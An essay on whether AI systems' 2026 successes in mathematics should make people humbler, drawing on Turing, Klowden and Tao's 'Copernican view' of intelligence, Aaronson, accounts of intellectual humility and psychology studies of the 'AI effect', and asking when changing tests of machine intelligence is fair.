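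Dennis Danielson, who studies the history of astronomy, argued in 2001 that medieval thinkers saw the center of the universe as its lowest point, where heavy and corruptible things collected. On that view, Copernicus arguably raised the Earth's status by moving it away from the center. Whether a discovery humbles people depends on how much they valued the position they lost.

We should also be wary of Freud's argument because he was using it to explain why people rejected psychoanalysis, which he put down to wounded feelings. But people can be hurt by a false theory as easily as by a true one. Someone may dismiss AI as a mere tool or fear it as a rival for good reasons, so Cambria and colleagues take a similar risk when they describe both reactions as psychological defenses.

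### Turing on the wish to be superior

Turing discussed the same feelings in 1950, in the paper that proposed his test. He considered the objection that thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope they are impossible. He remarked that people like to believe they are superior to the rest of creation, and would most like to be *necessarily* superior, because then they could never lose their commanding position. He expected this wish to be strongest among intellectuals, who value thinking more than others do and are more inclined to base their belief in human superiority on it. He thought the objection called for consolation more than refutation.

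Turing saw a double standard in how people judge machines. Mathematicians had proved that any machine of a certain kind must fail to answer some questions correctly, and people might feel superior when they catch one failing. Turing replied that people often give wrong answers too, and that nobody had proved human minds free of such limits. He added that a person who outwits one machine hasn't outwitted every possible machine.

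### A Copernican view of minds

Tanya Klowden, who studies art, and Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, ask in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (2026) how people should respond if AI comes to match experts in every practical respect. They consider three responses and reject them all.

One response to machine intelligence is to reduce a field to its technique. A mathematician could say that mathematics is only the manipulation of symbols by exact rules, and an artist could aim only to meet a client's specifications. It would then make no difference whether a person or a machine did the work. Klowden and Tao object that this view doesn't help with practical questions, such as how to motivate students or which problems are worth studying.

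People could instead claim that they have a permanent special status and that machines lack "true" understanding however well they perform. Klowden and Tao compare this to the "god of the gaps", the habit of finding evidence for God in whatever science has not yet explained. The list of things that only people can do keeps getting shorter. Klowden and Tao suspect that people who claim a special status are denying the uncomfortable truth that some human abilities may not be much more sophisticated than the programs that imitate them.

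Some AI enthusiasts expect machines to make human thought pointless. Klowden and Tao think that people who acted on this belief could lose the ability to monitor or even understand the systems they depended on. They cite chess as a counterexample to the enthusiasts' view. Grandmasters have been unable to beat the best programs for decades, yet people still play, and use the programs to train and test new ideas.

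Klowden and Tao suggest a "Copernican view" of intelligence. Astronomers found that the Earth moves around the Sun, that the Sun moves around the center of the galaxy, and that the universe has no center. They came to assume that the Earth has no special place in the laws of nature. Human intelligence might likewise be one "planet" among several, different from the others in many ways but in the same basic category. People could still care most about human concerns, just as they care more about the Earth than about Mars.

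The comparison with the Copernican revolution helps because it separates where people stand from what they may care about, but it is weaker as evidence. Newton's laws predicted the motion of both the Earth and the other planets, which gave astronomers a strong reason to put them in one category. No theory yet does this for brains and language models. Agüera y Arcas's definition of intelligence as prediction covers both, but it doesn't explain how either works. Tao, who speaks of a cognitive Copernican revolution in Patel's interview *Terence Tao*, recognizes that a good idea can arrive before its evidence. He points out in the interview that Copernicus's model was at first less accurate than the Earth-centered one it replaced.

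People could also be unusual under the Copernican view. The Earth obeys the same laws as every other planet, but it is the only one where anyone has found life.

### What Tao and Aaronson said later

In March 2026, Klowden and Tao judged that AI working entirely alone could not yet resolve deep mathematical conjectures, but they warned that this assessment might become outdated. By October it was, because OpenAI's model was settling famous problems, usually after a single prompt. That month, Tao (2026) described an "era of proof abundance" in *Math 2.0*, in which people increasingly need no special expertise to get solutions to problems that once seemed difficult. He added that AI was still inadequate at many other tasks, and that most problems at the frontier of mathematics remained unsolved even after massive computation.

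Aaronson (2026) revised his views more dramatically. A week after the Navier–Stokes announcement, he wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that even skeptical computer scientists would once have said that the time to panic was when machines could solve such problems. He said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligent machines, had been right about the greatest challenge of our lifetimes, and that he himself had been wrong. He no longer expected anyone to need him to prove a theorem.

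### The argument in steps

The argument from displacement runs roughly as follows:

1. People have thought human intelligence special because nothing else could do what it does.
2. Machines can now do many of those things, and some of them better than anyone.
3. Machines do them by ordinary arithmetic, improved largely through scale.
4. So human intelligence is less special than people thought.
5. So people should be humbler about themselves.

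Whether step 4 follows depends on whether "special" refers to level, mechanism or standing.

Machine intelligence gives people good reason to be humbler about their level of ability in mathematics and other fields where a computer can check the answers. The case is weaker for research taste and everyday office work, where people still often do better. Most individuals also have little new reason to be humbler. Hardly anyone could have proved the Unique Games Conjecture, and nearly everybody was already worse at mathematics than many other people.

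Machine intelligence would show that human intelligence has no special mechanism only if similar performance had similar causes. That premise is unreliable, since airliners and birds both fly but do so by different means. Without it, the success of machines only weakens the case for a special human mechanism. Counts of neurons in people and other primates are more direct evidence that the human brain is built in an ordinary way.

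To conclude that people should be humbler about their standing, the argument needs the moral premise that people's worth depends on being the most intelligent beings around. Nothing in steps 1 to 3 supports that premise.

Step 5 has a separate problem because it moves from a claim about rank to a recommendation about attitude. Someone could accept that people no longer rank first and still ask why that should make them humble.

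### Machines made from human work

People built these machines and wrote most of what the machines learned from, so the machines' success could be seen as a human achievement. At the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, Terence Tao credited much of AI's success in mathematics to the precise definitions, mature theories and textbooks that mathematicians had built up over centuries, according to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova*, a 2025 document on AI and human intelligence, goes further and describes AI as a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial form of it.

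Ada Lovelace made an early version of this objection in 1843, when she wrote that Charles Babbage's planned computer could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied by asking who could be certain that their own original work had not simply grown from what their teachers taught them. Every mathematician learns from earlier ones, and a student can still surpass the teacher. Where an ability came from helps us decide who deserves credit for it, but not who is better at proving theorems now.

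The objection does affect who has reason to feel humbled. A large model draws on the writing of millions of people, so no single mathematician competes with it on equal terms. A reasonable person might therefore become more modest about individual brilliance and prouder of what people have made together. In *Offloading Ourselves*, Boyd asks whether turning sand into machines that begin to surpass us should exalt or humble us, and it could do both.

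### Worth and consciousness

Many people deny that intelligence was ever the source of human worth. *Antiqua et Nova* bases that worth on the belief that God created people in his image, so someone in a coma has the same dignity as a brilliant mathematician. One secular account, Immanuel Kant's, bases dignity on the capacity to act on moral principles, which doesn't require being clever. *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics* distinguishes this unconditional worth, which nothing can reduce, from a person's status, which humiliation can damage. AI could certainly lower the status of mathematicians, but it couldn't lower their worth if that worth is unconditional.

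Another argument doesn't depend on any theory of dignity. If being worse at mathematics than a machine made people worth less, being worse than other people would too, and most of us would always have been worth less than the great mathematicians. Few people who feel threatened by AI would accept that. Cambria and colleagues don't base human dignity on being the most intelligent either, so their "decentering" does not imply that people have lost any worth.

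Some thinkers, though, have based human standing on intelligence. Aristotle treated reason as what sets people apart from other animals, and later writers used it to justify human power over them. Anyone who still relies on that justification must either accept that a more intelligent machine could rightly treat people as people treat animals, or justify that treatment some other way.

Cambria and colleagues say that their claim doesn't depend on whether machines have conscious experiences, because it concerns only what machines can do. This narrower claim is easier to support, but someone who thinks people are special because they can suffer, love or enjoy music could accept every result of 2026 without changing that view. Still, consciousness probably doesn't make people unique, since many other animals very likely have it too.

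### What intellectual humility requires

In 2017 the philosopher Dennis Whitcomb and three colleagues defined intellectual humility as paying proper attention to one's intellectual limitations and owning them. Owning a limitation includes believing that one has it, admitting it when that matters, caring about it, and not becoming hostile when someone else points it out. For example, a mathematician who often gets minus signs wrong might admit this to a colleague and ask for a second check before publishing.

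This definition changes step 5, because humility depends on people's limits, not their rank. Human memory would be just as limited if nobody had ever built a computer. But machines can reveal limits that people had overlooked.

Some of the clearest reasons for humility concern people's judgments about what is hard and what is true. Many thought that playing chess well required general intelligence. Most experts on the unit distance problem believed a conjecture that OpenAI's model refuted. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held conjecture that certain logic puzzles take exponentially long to solve. That lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP, the most famous conjecture in computer science, from 97% to 95%. He went back up to 96% after the two companies released AI proofs of VP ≠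 VNP, a related statement about algebra. These small changes are a good example of intellectual humility, because Aaronson let new evidence correct his expert opinion in either direction.

Humility is also a reason not to treat human intelligence as a ceiling. Human brains evolved under limits on energy and on the size of a baby's head, and neither limit applies to a data center. Chess programs kept improving after they reached the level of the world champion.

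People have as much reason not to exaggerate what machines have shown as they have to be humbler about themselves. In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took 39. Tao (2026) wrote in September that there was no clear frontier between the problems AI could solve and those it couldn't. He blamed this partly on the speed of change and partly on AI companies not disclosing their negative results. Outsiders therefore can't tell how far the successes extend.

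Cambria and colleagues are careful not to claim that AI has broad "cognitive superiority", and speak of strong performance at particular tasks. But they also conclude that intelligence, creativity and rationality are "functional rather than ontological", which roughly means that whether a system has these traits depends on what it can do. This is a philosophical position that examples of impressive performance can't establish, and Block's imaginary table of conversations was meant to show that it is false.

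Being humble is different from having a low opinion of oneself. Whitcomb and his colleagues regard dwelling too much on one's limitations as a fault as well. A runner can accept that cars are faster without feeling ashamed of running. The philosopher Günther Anders used the term "Promethean shame" for what people feel when they compare themselves with the perfection of their own machines. Someone who feels this shame has concluded from the comparison that they are worth less.

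*Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* took up Anders's idea by examining how language models rate people and AI systems. The models rated the AI system higher only on productivity, and rated people higher on intrinsic worth and emotional perceptiveness. Only the difference in intrinsic worth held up well under further checks. These ratings might reflect attitudes in human culture, but they could also come from how developers train models to talk about people and AI.

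### How people respond to news about AI

The "AI effect" originally meant people's tendency to stop regarding something as intelligent once a machine can do it. *Why We Keep Moving the Goalposts on Artificial Intelligence* (Gustafson, Goldberg and Gustafson, 2024) quotes the computer scientist Larry Tesler's remark that intelligence is "whatever machines haven’t done yet". The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin use the same term for a change in what people consider essentially human.

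*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) lists ten traits that people seemed to share with AI, such as using logic, using language and remembering things, and ten that seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humor, being moral and feeling love. A survey of 200 people confirmed the division. Respondents thought people were better than AI on every trait, but only slightly on the shared ones and by a wide margin on the rest.

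About 800 other people then read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable qualities of trees, and rated how essential each trait was to being human. Those who read about AI rated the distinctively human traits as more essential than those who read about trees did. In a later experiment, simply telling people that AI was improving had the same effect.

Santoro and Monin had also expected people to downgrade the traits they shared with AI, but this didn't happen. People who read about AI considered logic just as essential to being human as other people did. They added to their idea of human nature without giving up the traits machines now share, which is less evasive than "moving the goalposts" suggests.

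The ratings came right after the reading, so they don't show whether the change lasts. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin note that they ran the studies in the months before ChatGPT made language models widely known. They wonder whether people who use these tools every day would still feel threatened. The list of traits may also be out of date, since people who chat with a language model today might well say it has a personality.

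Later studies found similar shifts in other settings. *Moving the Goal Posts* found that after ChatGPT's release, both Reddit users discussing art and professional reviewers on the website Artnet gave more weight to qualities that AI-made art can't have. In an experiment, people who had first evaluated a sculpture made by AI also gave more weight to such qualities.

In *Defending Human Identity*, Jiaqian Wang (2026) summarizes ten studies of people who believe that AI's gains are people's losses. This belief made AI seem a greater threat to human identity, and people responded partly by denying that AI was competent. The effect was stronger when AI outperformed people and on tasks that both can do. Denying AI's competence is most likely to be a mistake in these cases.

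Machines can also lower people's opinion of one another. In *AI-induced dehumanization*, people who dealt with socially and emotionally skilled machines tended to see a humanlike mind in those machines. They then judged real people, including employees, to be less human and were more willing to mistreat them. The effect weakened when the machine had abilities no person could have, because people then saw a contrast between the machine and humans. So machines that resemble people may harm how people regard one another more than machines that are obviously different.

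### When is it fair to change the test?

Even if people change their standards because they feel threatened, the new standards may be better than the old ones. When a machine passes a test, either it has the ability the test was meant to measure, or the test was a poor measure of that ability.

Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a machine can reason in general, and you are 80% confident that a certain test measures this. A machine with the ability always passes. A machine without it never passes if the test is sound, but passes half the time if the test is flawed. If the machine passes, then by Bayes' rule the chance that it has the ability rises from 10% to 53%, and your confidence in the test falls from 80% to 42%.

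Both numbers should change, so it is a mistake to conclude only that the test was bad. If the machine passes a second, equally good test that shares no flaws with the first, the probability that it has the ability rises to 92%. The second pass counts for less if both tests share a weakness, such as covering only questions with checkable answers.

It was fair to stop using chess as a test of intelligence. The program that beat the world champion in 1997 could only play chess, and anyone could confirm that without caring who had won. For the same reason, skill at chess wouldn't show that a person was intelligent if they could do nothing else.

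A standard that only machines have to meet is more suspicious. Klowden and Tao observe that people forgive one another for rote learning and lucky guesses, but when a language model does the same, they call it a "stochastic parrot", meaning that it strings words together without understanding. Monin makes a similar point about those who dismiss AI as mere mimicry, since people learn by imitation too. Aaronson (2026) used "stochastic parrots" as a joke in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*.

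It also helps if the definition of the ability stays the same while the tests change. *Summits and Goalposts* suggests that a fourth version of the ARC puzzles wouldn't move the goalposts. Each version is another attempt to measure intelligence as Chollet defined it in 2019. The complaint would be fair if he changed the definition every time a model did well.

Aaronson calls the unfair version a "shell game". People say that nobody ever denied AI could do its latest feat, although they had denied it themselves, and then name another feat that would change their minds. He recommends imagining that this year's news had arrived 20 years ago and asking what we would have concluded then. This is a good way to catch people misrepresenting their earlier views. But our earlier standards could have been honest mistakes. For example, someone in 1960 who took skill at chess as proof of general intelligence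 would have been wrong about Deep Blue in 1997.

Mathematicians are now revising their own standards, and this case is harder to judge. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (August 2026), Collas wrote that theorems and proofs were "always the residue" of mathematics, and that its real product is human understanding. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) also rejects the belief that mathematics is mainly for proving theorems. In *After Math* (2026), De Toffoli and Duede ask whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics, as many people think it has solved chess and Go.

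The idea that mathematicians' task is to help people understand mathematics is older than machines' success at proving theorems. Emphasizing it now looks suspicious, because the profession had long given its prizes and jobs largely for proving theorems, but the mathematician William Thurston made the argument in 1994. Mathematicians had also applied this standard to their colleagues. When two of them used a computer in 1976 to prove that four colors are enough for any map, many others were unhappy with a proof they couldn't check by hand.

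Tao's defense of the change is better than one that relies on the word "always". In *Math 2.0* he calls solving problems a proxy for more valuable goals, and says it was a fairly accurate one while proofs were scarce. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) he explains that the goals of mathematics used to advance together, but can stop doing so when people pursue one or two of them too hard. On this account, theorems were a useful measure of progress but became a worse one once machines could produce them in bulk.

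The proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis takes up 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct its ideas for themselves, which may take years. That is a reasonable thing for mathematicians to want, but it can't serve as a test of whether machines are intelligent, because no machine can meet it alone if it requires people to understand the proof.

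Explaining a proof is a better test, because a machine could pass it. Klowden and Tao suggested in March that explaining and defending the creative process behind a proof could still distinguish people from AI. They also asked whether people would change the test again if machines learned to do that too. Mathematicians who accept this test now should be prepared to pass a model that can explain clearly how it found a proof and answer their questions about it.
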